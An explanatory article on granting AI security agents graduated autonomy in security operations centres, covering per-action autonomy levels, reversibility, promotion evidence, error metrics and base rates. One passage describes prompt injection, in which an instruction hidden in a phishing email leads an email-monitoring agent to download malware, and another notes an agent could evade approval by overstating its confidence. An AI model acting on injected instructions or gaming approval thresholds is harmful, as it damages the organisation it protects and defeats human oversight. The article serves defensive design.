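# Staged Autonomy and Promotion Criteria for AI Security Agents

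## What AI security agents do and what raising their autonomy means

A security operations centre (SOC) is the in-house or contracted team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Its work begins with alerts, which are automatic notices that activity on a computer, account or network matches a pattern that may indicate an attack. An AI security agent is software, now usually built around a large language model, that takes over part of this work. It reads the alert, collects evidence, reaches a decision and, if its owner permits, disables an account or cuts a machine off the network.

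Under staged autonomy, the SOC gives a new agent little freedom at first and raises its autonomy level as evidence about its past decisions builds up. The autonomy level is how independently the agent may take a given kind of action. Each increase is a promotion, and the most consequential one lets the agent act without a person's approval first.

### From alert to response

Several kinds of tool raise alerts. Endpoint software runs on laptops and servers and reports suspicious programs, while intrusion detection systems inspect network traffic. A security information and event management system, or SIEM, gathers the logs of these tools and raises its own alert when a combination of events matches a rule. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 86% of SOC staff said endpoint alerts trigger a response from their team, 78% named SIEM alerts and 77% named reports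 from users (Crowley, 2026, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*).

Someone must then triage the alert by deciding whether to close it as benign or escalate it for investigation. The decision depends heavily on local knowledge. In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), one analyst describes a surge of odd network traffic that took the SOC a good deal of effort. It came from a new security tool that the organisation had installed without telling the analysts. If the alert is escalated, an investigator works out what happened and how far it spread. The response may then be to block an address, disable an account or isolate a machine.

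A break-in at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois in November 2021 shows how quickly these steps can become urgent. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, reconstructs it. At 3:42 a.m. an attacker connected to a misconfigured database server, and two minutes later downloaded three files to it, at least one malicious. The attacker then used the server to scan other machines and guess passwords, which set off more than a thousand alerts. Analysts confirmed the malicious download, blocked traffic to and from the server, and later restored an image of it for forensic study. Of 227 successful attacks over twenty years, the centre detected 66% on the day they happened, but investigations took 53 days on average.

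### What an agent adds to rules and playbooks

SOCs automated parts of this work long before language models. A detection rule fires whenever a fixed condition holds. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed an analyst whose customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers try to inject through websites, so every sale triggered an attack alert. The SOC could not switch the rule off because real attacks meet the same condition.

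A playbook is a written procedure for one type of alert, and many SOCs run playbooks as scripts. For example, if a file matches known malware, the script isolates the machine and opens a ticket. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes these scripts as rigid, because predefined rules often fail on attack patterns that the rule writers did not foresee. According to the paper, language models can work with unstructured material, such as logs and written reports, and summarise an incident in plain language.

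Acting without prior approval is therefore not new. Since 2020, the supercomputing centre has run a router that blocks the addresses behind some alerts in real time, with no person involved. An engineer can read a script beforehand and know what it will do when its condition holds, but an agent chooses its steps case by case. The engineer can learn much less from an agent's configuration settings, so the SOC has to judge the agent largely by its record.

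During triage, an agent can look up the user and machine involved in an alert, compare the alert with earlier ones, and close or escalate it with a written reason. Microsoft (2026) sells such an agent and recently extended it to alerts about cloud services and user identities. During an investigation, an agent can choose each query based on the result of the last, as an analyst would. During response, it can propose an action or take it. Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos told PCQuest that autonomous functions review, resolve and close more than half of the cases in the company's managed service. This is the vendor's own figure, and it counts all closed cases, whether or not they were closed correctly. Bugal also said that some protective measures, such as stopping a user from opening further sessions, can begin before the investigation ends.

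### Right and wrong decisions

A triage decision can end in four ways. Escalating a malicious alert is correct, while escalating a benign one takes up an analyst's time needlessly. Closing a benign alert is also correct, and these closures account for most of the labour an agent saves. Closing a malicious alert is a missed attack. This error is the hardest to notice, because a closed alert leaves the queue and nobody has a reason to reopen it.

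Response actions go wrong in two ways. The agent may act on a harmless machine, which stops an employee from working or interrupts a service, and somebody usually complains. It may also fail to act on a compromised machine, which lets the attacker continue.

People make the same errors. In 2013, before attackers stole customers' card data from the American retailer Target, a newly installed detection tool found the malware and raised an alarm. The company's SOC in Bangalore correctly escalated the alarm, but its SOC in Minneapolis ignored it. The tool could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's security staff had disabled that function. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is common, since most SOCs distrust automated decisions that might disrupt the business.

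The term "false positive" can be confusing because security staff use it for two different errors. A detector makes one when it raises an alert on harmless activity, and an agent makes one when it treats that alert as malicious. An agent that closes the alert has handled it correctly. The agent's false-positive rate is the share of benign alerts that it treats as malicious. The share of all alerts that turn out to be benign depends on the detectors and the organisation they monitor, and it can be 99% even when the agent makes hardly any mistakes.

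There is more than one kind of harmless alert. Some of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees used "false alarm" only for an alert with no security event behind it, and "benign trigger" for an alert that correctly matches its rule but has a legitimate explanation, such as an outdated version of Java that a company knowingly keeps. Yang and colleagues add the attack attempt, which is malicious but fails. A SOC has to decide how to label failed attempts before it counts anything, because an agent's miss rate depends on whether every blocked password guess counts as an attack.

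Misses also have two causes. The agent may misjudge an alert, or the alerts may contain nothing that reveals the attack. Four of the eleven successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could match against the alert logs left no trace in the network alerts that anyone could have used to detect them. An agent triaging those alerts could not have caught these four, and its miss rate on alerts would not include them. An agent can therefore have a low miss rate on alerts while the organisation overlooks many attacks.

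### How many alerts, and how many are benign

Published alert counts differ by a factor of more than a thousand. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) gives a median of roughly 100 alerts a day, from a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners for the vendor Prophet Security. *AI Overload* (BriefGlance, 2026) reports an average above 4,300 a day, from a survey of 649 practitioners that the research firm Ponemon Institute ran for the vendor Crogl. The supercomputing centre's network monitor alone produced between 24,000 and 134,000 a day, for a SOC of nine people. The counts differ partly because a few very large organisations pull an average far above the median. Another reason is probably that some teams count every notice from every tool, while others count only what remains after the SIEM has combined them.

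Analysts cannot read all of these alerts. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a commercially sponsored paper, calculates that 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes each would occupy nearly 94 full-time analysts. SOCs therefore leave many alerts unexamined, an average of 28% in the Prophet Security survey, according to Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026). Microsoft's *Unify now or pay later* (2026) reports 42%, based on a survey of 300 professionals that the research firm Omdia ran for Microsoft in mid-2025, and the Ponemon figures imply 63%. The finding that many alerts go unexamined is credible, but the exact percentages are less reliable because all three come from research sponsored by companies that sell products promising to relieve the problem.

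The benign share is even harder to determine. Respondents to the Omdia survey estimated that 46% of alerts are false positives. Yang and colleagues instead classified 115 million logged alerts and found that 49% were benign triggers, at least 27% were failed attempts and only 0.01% belonged to successful attacks. More than 99.9% of the alerts therefore had no successful attack behind them, but many of these recorded hostile activity. The data come from a single research network that is unusually open to outside connections, so the proportions may differ at a bank or a hospital.

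Neither source supports the field's most quoted number, that up to 99% of SOC alerts can be false positives. Mohsin and colleagues attribute it to "studies", and a few pages later give a figure of up to 80%. The 99% comes from one interviewee in the paper by Alahmadi and colleagues, which has the figure in its title. The interviewee, a lead analyst at a British security provider, said that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". The study surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven SOCs. It recorded what they thought of their alarms and did not count the alarms. Alahmadi and colleagues add that the analyst's 99% was mostly benign triggers and is not necessarily a measure of how well the tools work. One survey respondent reported a single real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another reported 50 in every 200.

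### How far organisations let AI act

Most SOCs now use AI in some form. Of Crowley's 444 respondents, 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. Kohgadai's numbers look lower, with 40% running AI in the SOC and another 56% evaluating or piloting it. Both can be true if many analysts use AI tools on their own before their employer deploys one, which is how Crowley describes the situation.

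Written policy lags behind the use of AI in security. In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), 41% of 536 practitioners said their organisation uses generative AI for security tasks under strict policy, and 39% said it does so informally, with no policy. In the same survey, 39% reported using AI for automated incident response. These shares overstate adoption across the field because every respondent's organisation was already using AI or planning to.

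Far fewer let the AI act alone. Among the AI users in Bromiley's survey, 7% described their deployment as fully autonomous, with very little oversight. The most direct figures come from Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), which draws on 1,500 cybersecurity professionals. In *Chapter 3*, its section on operations, 14% said that AI in their SOC can act independently, including some remediation, while 70% said that it can act with human approval and 13% that it only recommends. Darktrace sells such AI, so it has an interest in the subject, but little reason to make independent action look rare. If its sample is at all representative, most SOCs in 2026 still require human approval before AI acts.

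Their caution has some basis in experience. About two-thirds of Bromiley's respondents said that AI guidance had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year. Only 37% said they were confident in AI triage without human review, and 30% were confident in AI confirming that a threat is real without review.

### The decision, in one example

A hypothetical SOC receives 10,000 alerts a month, 100 of them malicious and 9,900 benign. Its agent closes or escalates each alert, and an analyst checks every closure. The agent also proposes 60 workstation isolations a month, and a person approves or rejects each one. The number of isolations need not match the number of malicious alerts, since one infected machine can set off several alerts and many attacks don't call for isolation.

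These invented figures show why the two tasks need separate treatment. An agent that closed every alert would be right 99% of the time but miss all 100 attacks. At ten minutes an alert, the full queue takes analysts about 1,670 hours a month, the work of ten people, so letting the agent close alerts unchecked could save a great deal of labour. Sixty isolation approvals at ten minutes each take only ten hours, so removing them saves almost no labour. The benefit is a faster response. The attacker in Illinois went from the first connection to the download in two minutes, at an hour when few people are at their desks.

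The mistakes also differ in their consequences. In the invented SOC, raising the rate of needless escalations by one percentage point adds 99 alerts, which take an analyst about sixteen hours. Raising the rate of missed attacks by one percentage point adds a single missed attack, which may come to nothing or may become a breach. In the Prophet Security survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert nobody investigated had later turned into a material incident, and an alert that an agent wrongly closes is just as unattended. Wrongly isolating a machine may disrupt one employee's morning, or do far more harm if the machine runs something that others depend on. One interviewee in Alahmadi and colleagues' study said that fines begin when a customer's systems become unavailable. The harm from failing to isolate a compromised machine depends on what the attacker does next.

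The human check that a promotion removes is also imperfect. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed twelve employees of a working SOC real alarms from that SOC, and the employees' verdicts were correct in 83% of cases. Twelve people in one organisation are too few to establish a general rate, but the result shows that human approval cannot be treated as error-free. For each kind of action, the SOC therefore has to compare the agent acting alone with the agent acting under a person's approval, including that person's errors and delays. Promotion is justified when the evidence shows that the agent alone would do no more harm, or that the extra harm is small enough to accept for the time saved.

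## Setting autonomy levels for each kind of action

Before a SOC can raise an agent's autonomy, it has to choose between setting one level for the whole agent and setting a separate level for each action class. An action class, such as reading logs or isolating workstations, is a group of actions that would do similar harm if done in error and are similarly easy to undo.

A single autonomy level for the whole agent is easier to set and explain than a level for each kind of action. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, took roughly this approach in June 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), OWASP sorts deployments into six types, from tools that staff adopt without approval to agents that an organisation builds itself, and compares the type with the maturity of the organisation's controls.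 If the controls fall short, the organisation can strengthen them or reduce the agent's permissions. This helps managers decide whether they are ready to run an agent, but not whether that agent may take a specific action, such as isolating a laptop, on its own.

A single autonomy level becomes a problem once the agent performs several kinds of action. If the SOC sets the level low enough for disabling accounts, analysts must also approve every log search and the agent saves little time, but a level high enough for log searches lets the agent disable accounts on its own. *L0–L4 Automation Maturity*, part of AiSOC's product documentation, similarly says that a SOC will let an agent post a chat message but not disable the chief executive's account at 2 a.m. on a Sunday.

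In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work a machine can take over into four functions, each of which can be automated to a different degree: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A SOC could let software collect all the evidence on an alert while a person still chooses the response. The researchers advised designers to look first at the effect on the people involved, such as changes in workload and loss of skill, and then at the machine's reliability and how serious a wrong outcome would be.

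Their four functions are stages of a decision, so they don't distinguish one response from another. Searching a mailbox and emptying it, for example, both belong to the stage of carrying out an action. A SOC therefore also has to classify actions by what they change.

### What the numbers mean

Most numbered scales for AI agents borrow from J3016, a driving standard from the engineering standards body SAE International. The standard has six levels, from no automation at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. At Level 3, the car drives itself under defined conditions and the driver takes over when asked. At Level 4, the car still drives itself only under defined conditions, but it doesn't need the driver to take over. AiSOC calls the comparison with driving loose because a SOC, unlike a driver, can reverse many of its actions.

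Mohsin and colleagues adapted the driving scale into five levels for a SOC, from manual work to almost no oversight. They define Level 2 as the agent acting with human approval, but later group it with Level 3 under arrangements in which analysts monitor the agent and step in when needed. This blurs the scale's most important distinction, because approving an action beforehand is a very different safeguard from watching it happen.

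The levels are easier to apply if the SOC defines each one by when a person checks the action:

| Level | What the agent does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Nothing | All the work |
| L1, advisory | Recommends or drafts | Performs every action |
| L2, supervised | Performs the action | Approves each action beforehand |
| L3, conditional | Acts alone within written limits | Decides everything outside the limits |
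| L4, independent | Acts alone | Reviews a record afterwards |

When an action moves from L1 to L2, the agent starts carrying it out, but a person still makes every decision. Moving to L3 removes the approval step, so this promotion needs the strongest evidence. The agent in the invented SOC works at L2 for isolations.

### A formula for the level

Mohsin and colleagues also propose a formula for choosing the level. It treats autonomy, A, as a number from 0, where people do everything, to 1, where the agent does:

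A = 1 − (λ1·C + λ2·R)(1 − T)

C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk and T is the analysts' trust in the agent, each scored from 0 to 1. The weights λ1 and λ2 set how much complexity and risk count. The first bracket represents the reasons for caution, and the second represents how far the analysts are from full trust. People keep the remaining share of control, 1 − A.

Suppose the invented SOC scores workstation isolation at C = 0.4 and R = 0.8, sets trust at T = 0.7 and gives both weights the value 0.5. The first bracket is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 and the second is 0.3. Their product is 0.18, so A = 1 − 0.18 = 0.82. Mohsin and colleagues place Level 3 at about 0.7 to 0.8 and Level 4 at about 0.9 to 1.0, so 0.82 falls between them and doesn't clearly assign isolation to either level.

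A SOC could redraw those ranges, but the formula's treatment of trust is harder to fix. When T = 1, the second bracket is zero and A is 1 for every action, including one that wipes the organisation's only backup. When the agent has no trust at all (T = 0), a simple, low-risk task with C = R = 0.1 still gets A = 0.9, which is Level 4.

Another weakness is that Mohsin and colleagues do not derive the weights from data. If the invented SOC sets both weights to 1, the score for the same isolation drops from 0.82 to 0.64, which falls in the gap between Levels 2 and 3. The weights also don't have to add up to 1, so A can fall outside its intended range of 0 to 1. With both weights at 1, the formula gives −1 for a task of maximum complexity and risk and an agent with a trust score of 0. The paper also assigns autonomy ranges directly to sample tasks, such as 0.8 to 1.0 for blocking a known malicious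 address, without giving the numerical scores behind them.

Trust has its own formula:

T = α1·E + α2·P + α3·(1 − U)

E measures how well the agent explains its decisions, P its past performance and U its uncertainty. The three weights add up to 1, so good explanations can make up for bad results. With equal weights, an agent with perfect explanations, no uncertainty and a performance score of only 0.1 reaches T = 0.7, the same trust as in the isolation example.

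The formula also does not account for the number of cases used to calculate P. If P is the share of correct decisions, 19 correct out of 20 and 1,900 out of 2,000 both give 0.95, although the second record is much stronger evidence. The formula is a useful reminder to consider complexity, risk and trust together, but a SOC should not use its output as a promotion threshold.

The paper's case study does not test the formula. Mohsin and colleagues ran exercises on a simulated port with 55 virtual machines, where attackers tampered with depth sensors, an iron ore conveyor belt and an autonomous train. An assistant called CyberAlly, built on one of OpenAI's language models, helped the defenders. At first, analysts checked everything it produced. They then gave it more freedom with routine work, and by the end it could isolate some machines itself.

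Mohsin and colleagues report that investigation time fell from three hours to one and response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. False positives fell from 70% to 35%, which probably means the share of alerts reaching analysts that were benign. That share can fall even if the assistant misses attacks. For example, if 30 of 100 alerts are malicious and the assistant passes on 24 of them along with 13 benign ones, the benign share falls to 35%, but the assistant has wrongly closed six malicious alerts.

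Mohsin and colleagues report no miss rate, no count of wrong isolations and no measured value for trust. They mention that analysts reversed some unintended blocks and that misclassifications were rare, but give no counts. The exercises show that a team can raise autonomy in steps and work faster, but not that each step was safe.

### Sorting actions by what they change

A SOC can start with five broad classes of action. Reading means querying logs, tickets or mailboxes. Writing changes something in a way the agent can reverse, such as disabling an account. Sending covers messages to anyone outside the team that runs the agent, and nobody can reliably take those back. Spending commits money or computing quota. Deleting removes something the agent cannot restore by itself.

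Writing and deleting are the hardest to tell apart. The SOC can list every change an action makes and check whether the agent could reverse each one in the same system, with the permissions it already has and without a saved copy. The action is a write if the agent could reverse all of them, and a delete otherwise.

An agent can undo the isolation of a workstation by reconnecting the machine through the same security product. It cannot reliably undo emptying a mailbox, stopping a running program or quarantining a file. Stopping a program destroys whatever it held in memory, which may include the only trace of an attacker. Recovering a quarantined file depends on a stored copy that the product may discard after some days.

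An action that is safe only while a backup works should still carry the warning that it deletes something, because the backup may not exist when someone needs it. The SOC can record the backup separately as a safeguard.

The test shows whether a change can be undone, but not how much damage it does in the meantime. Editing a ticket and isolating a hospital's prescription server both count as writes, while quarantining one harmless file counts as a delete but may disrupt nobody. The five classes are therefore too broad to have one autonomy level each, and a SOC has to split them further, for instance by putting workstation isolation and server isolation in separate classes.

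Two questions help decide which actions need approval: how much damage one wrong action could do before someone stops or undoes it (its blast radius), and whether people can undo it faster than the damage spreads. Wrongly isolating one employee's computer for ten minutes is acceptable. Wrongly isolating a payment server may make thousands of transactions fail before anyone reconnects it, even though reconnecting takes one click in both cases. People should approve an action beforehand if they can't undo it quickly enough.

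Read-only actions also need limits because attackers can hide instructions in the emails, files and logs that security agents read, a technique called prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. An injected instruction can trigger any action the agent may take without approval, and can also direct the agent to data it doesn't need. A SOC should therefore let the agent read only the data its task requires, and keep actions that could do serious damage at L2 or within tight limits when the agent reads material from outsiders.

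Some operations belong to more than one class. For example, disabling a customer's account and emailing the customer about it is both a write and a send. The lower of the two autonomy levels should apply to the whole operation, because otherwise the agent could send a message without approval by bundling it with another action. Likewise, if engineers cannot predict what a script will change, a person should inspect and approve each run.

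### Workstation isolation, worked through

The invented SOC can now record that the agent reads endpoint data at L4 and isolates machines at L2. An analyst approves each workstation isolation, but the head of incident response approves isolations of servers and all isolations in incidents involving more than five workstations. The SOC manager is responsible for the arrangement, and the head of incident response takes over after hours.

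The entry also records the remaining risk that a busy analyst could approve the agent's isolation of a machine the business depends on. Each isolation therefore pages the person on call, and the help desk can reconnect a machine within minutes.

The last part of the entry lists what would change the level. Three months of accurate isolations justifies moving the agent to L3, where it could isolate up to five workstations per incident on its own, but only after a high-confidence detection. Two wrong isolations keep the agent at L2 or return it there. The entry also sets a date when the permission expires unless someone renews it.

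Suppose a detector reports ransomware on one laptop at 3:40 a.m. with high confidence. Under L2 the laptop stays connected until an analyst responds, while under L3 the agent isolates it immediately. The agent still has to wait for the head of incident response if the ransomware reaches a sixth workstation or a server, and for an analyst if the detector's confidence is low.

The SOC should take the confidence from the detector or a fixed rule, not from the agent's statement of how sure it is. Otherwise the agent could remove the need for approval by expressing more certainty.

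The limits also determine how much approval time people save. If 40 of the 60 monthly proposals fell within them, people would still decide the other 20, and approval time would drop from ten hours a month to three hours and 20 minutes. These figures are again invented.

The two-error trigger is simple, but the error rate it represents depends on volume. The invented SOC handles about 180 proposed isolations a quarter, so if it carried out all of them, two errors would be a wrong-action rate of about 1.1%. At a smaller SOC with six isolations a quarter, two errors would be a rate of 33%. A quarter without errors would also be much weaker evidence at the smaller SOC, because six correct isolations are little basis for predicting the next hundred.

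### How products set the levels

A written autonomy level has no effect unless the SOC's tools enforce it. Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's endpoint security product, offered automation settings before language-model agents became common. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* distinguishes full automation, in which the product removes threats by itself, from semi-automation, in which some actions wait for approval.

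CIAOPS's *Defender for Endpoint remediation levels* (2022), a blog post based on Microsoft's documentation, lists five settings for automated response. One turns it off and another allows it in full. The three in between require approval for files in all folders, files outside temporary folders, or only files in core folders. The SOC applies a setting to a group of devices, so it can give test laptops more automation than payment servers.

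Defender thus divides actions mainly by machine and file location. This partly accounts for blast radius, since deleting a file from a core folder can do more harm than deleting a temporary download. Defender doesn't set separate levels for reading, sending and isolating.

The names of the settings can also be misleading. Defender has a separate function, automatic attack disruption, that contains compromised devices and accounts during an attack. Microsoft states that it can act without manual approval even on devices set to semi-automatic. To exclude a device group from automated containment, the SOC has to choose the setting with no automated response, which Microsoft advises for only a small number of devices. A SOC that chose "Semi" to approve every isolation would be at L2 on paper but could be at L3 or L4 in practice. It should test what the product does before relying on the setting's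 name.

Vendors can also raise the autonomy level themselves. israelcohen (2021) announced on Microsoft's blog, in *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, that customers who had opted into public previews would move by default from approving every remediation to full automation. According to CIAOPS, full automation was already the default from August 2020 for new customers who had not defined device groups. Microsoft presented the change as better protection, and it may have been, but the SOC still has to notice such a change because it is in effect a promotion that nobody in the organisation decided on.

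AiSOC builds the levels around blast radius instead. Its customers choose one tier, and the tier determines which actions run alone:

| AiSOC tier | Actions that run without approval |
|---|---|
| L0 | None |
| L1 | Sending chat messages, opening tickets, searching logs |
| L2 | Also quarantining files and running antivirus scans |
| L3 | Also blocking addresses, stopping programs and resetting passwords |
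| L4 | Also isolating machines and disabling accounts, if pre-approved for that type of action and target |

A single tier gives some actions more autonomy than others. Customers can also override the tier for one type of action, which AiSOC recommends as the gradual way to reach L3. The product logs each decision to run, queue or block an action, so the SOC can review those decisions before it grants more autonomy.

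AiSOC's tiers don't match the general scale defined earlier. At L2 in AiSOC, the agent quarantines files on its own, whereas at L2 in the general scale, a person approves each action. Isolating a workstation within written limits is L3 in the general scale but requires L4 in AiSOC. If a vendor calls its agent "Level 3", a buyer should ask which actions it takes without approval and on which machines.

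AiSOC places its typical customer at L2 and its more experienced customers at L3 for selected actions. It says anyone claiming more autonomy is running a narrow demonstration or counting recommendations as actions. This is a vendor's account of its own customers and competitors, but it fits the survey results, which show that most SOCs still require approval.

### What governments want people to approve

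The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers AI agents in general, not just those used in security. It advises organisations to require human approval before agents take high-impact actions, and wherever an error would do serious harm. Its examples are system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. A person should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out, which matters in a SOC because the logs are also evidence of what the agent did.

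The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend that the people who design or operate the system, rather than the agent, decide when approval is necessary and classify the agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. A second agent may catch a careless error, but two agents built on the same model could easily make the same mistake.

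Australia's Digital Transformation Agency sets a similar rule for government bodies. It lets them either require approval at defined points or have a person supervise who can step in, and it asks them to have a way to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions.

The six agencies do not list isolating a machine among their examples of high-impact actions, and whether it counts as one depends on the machine. A SOC could reasonably place a receptionist's laptop below that threshold and a domain controller, the server that handles logins for a whole organisation, above it. The guidance supports a separate autonomy level for each but gives no numerical boundary between them.

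One sentence in the six-agency guidance is much stricter, telling organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Applied literally, this would rule out much of a SOC agent's work, since even security logs contain sensitive information. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was more favourable to defensive uses in a statement of 24 July 2026, saying that agents could greatly strengthen cyber defenders. It still recommended starting with lower-risk uses, keeping approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, and extending autonomy only as confidence and assurance grow. The two documents are most consistent when read as advice about where to begin, with high-impact actions still requiring approval even after other actions are given more autonomy.

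### Making an action easier to undo

A SOC can raise an action's autonomy level without improving the agent by changing the action so that mistakes do less harm. For example, an agent that removes phishing emails from employees' mailboxes might delete them permanently. One wrong decision could then destroy a contract or an invoice, so a person should approve each removal. If the agent instead moves the emails to a searchable quarantine, administrators can return a legitimate message within minutes. The SOC can then accept more errors from the agent and may reasonably let it handle routine removals at L3.

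The removal still counts as a delete under the earlier test, because recovery depends on the quarantine. The higher autonomy level is justified only while the quarantine works and keeps messages long enough for someone to notice they are gone. If the SOC shortens the retention period from 30 days to two, it has to reconsider the autonomy level.

The SOC can sometimes replace a delete with a reversible write. For example, an agent can switch off old firewall rules instead of removing them, and an engineer can switch a rule back on if an application stops working. A person can approve permanent removal some months later, once it is clear that nothing depended on the rule. Switching off a rule is then a write at L3, and removing it remains a delete at L2. The agent's account should not have permission to remove rules by itself, because telling an agent not to delete is a much weaker safeguard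 than denying its account that permission.

Under full automation, Defender lists completed actions in a history, and Microsoft's *Configure automated investigation and remediation capabilities* says that users can undo a remediation if necessary. An undo function helps only if somebody notices the error in time. Employees notice quickly when a laptop loses its connection, but they may not notice a missing email for weeks. The SOC should therefore measure how long people take to discover and reverse a wrong action, not just check whether it can be undone.

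Undoing an action doesn't undo its consequences. An agent can revoke access it granted by mistake, but it can't recover documents copied in the meantime. Reconnecting a workstation doesn't bring back the hour its user lost. Reversibility reduces the harm from an error and so lowers the standard of evidence for promotion, but the SOC still has to know how often errors occur.

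## Choosing the performance measures

An error rate is a number of errors divided by a number of cases, and the result depends heavily on which cases the SOC counts. Suppose the agent in the invented SOC escalates 95 of the month's 100 malicious alerts and 495 of the 9,900 benign ones. It closes the other 9,410, 5 of them malicious. Suppose also that 6 of its 60 proposed isolations are for machines that should stay connected. The same month then produces very different percentages:

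| Measure | Formula | Invented SOC |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | benign alerts escalated ÷ all benign alerts | 495 ÷ 9,900 = 5% |
| Miss rate | malicious alerts closed ÷ all malicious alerts | 5 ÷ 100 = 5% |
| Precision | malicious alerts escalated ÷ all alerts escalated | 95 ÷ 590 = 16.1% |
| Malicious share of closures | malicious alerts closed ÷ all alerts closed | 5 ÷ 9,410 = 0.05% |
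| Accuracy | correct decisions ÷ all alerts | 9,500 ÷ 10,000 = 95% |
| Wrong-action rate | wrong actions ÷ all actions taken | 6 ÷ 60 = 10%, without a reviewer |

Whether the agent may close alerts unchecked depends on how often it misses attacks, because the main harm from an unchecked closure is a missed attack. The false-positive rate and precision measure how much work the agent leaves for analysts. Here, 590 escalations at ten minutes each take about 98 hours a month, compared with 1,670 hours for the full queue.

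Whether the agent may isolate machines without approval depends on its wrong-action rate. While a person still approves each isolation, the SOC has to count wrong proposals as well as wrong isolations. Suppose the agent proposes 60 isolations in a month, six of them wrong, and the reviewer rejects five of the wrong ones and, by mistake, one correct one. Of the 54 isolations that go ahead, one is wrong, a rate of 1.9%. That rate measures the agent and the reviewer together. If the SOC relied on it to remove the reviewer, it would expect about one wrong isolation a month but get six.

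The wrong-action rate also leaves out failures to act. An agent that never isolates anything makes no wrong isolations, so the SOC must separately count the compromised machines the agent left connected.

Accuracy is the least useful of the six. The agent that closes every alert scores 99%, higher than the agent that catches 95 attacks. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) report a less extreme case in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed four days of recorded activity that included an attack, and had agents triage 1,247 of the resulting alerts by searching the logs. One method investigated each alert three times and took the majority verdict. It sent only 8.5% of alerts to analysts and missed 54.2% of the attack alerts, which still implies an accuracy of about 90%. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, so agents on newer models may miss fewer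 attack alerts.

### When attacks are rare

Only about one in six of the invented agent's escalations is malicious, although it escalates just 5% of benign alerts. The reason is the low base rate, which is the share of all alerts that are malicious. If b is the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false-positive rate, then:

precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

With b = 0.01 and m = f = 0.05, precision is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495), or 16.1%. Benign alerts outnumber malicious ones by 99 to 1, so a 5% false-positive rate produces about five times as many escalations as the attacks do. Catching every attack would raise precision only to 16.8%. Halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 27.7%, and reaching 50% would require a false-positive rate below 1%.

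Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) appears to be the first full statement of this problem in intrusion detection. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), uses the example of a small hypothetical network that produces a million log records a day. It has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so b is 0.00002. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one benign record in 100,000, about a third of its alarms would be false. If it raised a false alarm on one benign record in 1,000, about 98% would be false.

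Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness more than its ability to catch intrusions does. He also argued that people stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time. His evidence came from power stations and other industrial plants, because nobody had yet run experiments on this in computer security.

An agent that triages alerts starts from a higher base rate than Axelsson's detector because other tools have already discarded most harmless activity. A precision of 16% can also be acceptable for triage, because the alerts that reach analysts are sixteen times as likely to be malicious as those in the original queue. The same precision would be unacceptable for automatic isolation, because about five in six isolated machines would be harmless. As *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out, acting on every signal is costly when attackers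 are rare, but ignoring them makes the detector useless. The SOC therefore needs stronger evidence to isolate a machine than to escalate an alert.

Precision also changes when an agent moves from a vendor's test to a SOC with a different base rate of malicious alerts. AIDA, an agent system built by Tsegai and colleagues, reached 94.8% precision in a test where 18% of the alerts were malicious. The published results imply that it escalated 12 of the 1,022 benign alerts, a false-positive rate of 1.2%. With the same error rates in the invented SOC, AIDA would escalate about 97 malicious and 116 benign alerts, so its precision would be about 45%.

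Rare attacks have the opposite effect on closures and make them look safer than they are. If the invented agent missed nine attacks instead of five, 99.9% of its closures would still be correct. If it closed everything, 99% of its closures would be correct. Axelsson called this the base-rate fallacy "in reverse". A vendor's claim that 99% of closures are correct is therefore weak evidence that the agent catches attacks.

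The malicious share of closures still helps in deciding whether to review them. Analysts would need about 1,570 hours to review all 9,410 closures, or 314 hours per attack if they recognised all five attacks. A full review is worthwhile only if the average missed attack would cost the organisation more than it pays for 314 hours of analysts' time.

### Misses of different severity

Average damage is a poor guide when a few attacks cause most of the harm. A missed scan of a public website may do no harm, but an attacker who gains administrator rights undetected may take over the organisation's network.

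AIDA missed 7 of 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It caught 217 of the 220 alerts from two kinds of website scanning. It missed all three alerts about scans for network services, and one of the two about an attacker gaining higher privileges. Tsegai and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion from these five alerts, but the overall miss rate depends almost entirely on the website scans. AIDA could have missed both privilege alerts and still had a miss rate of 3.6%.

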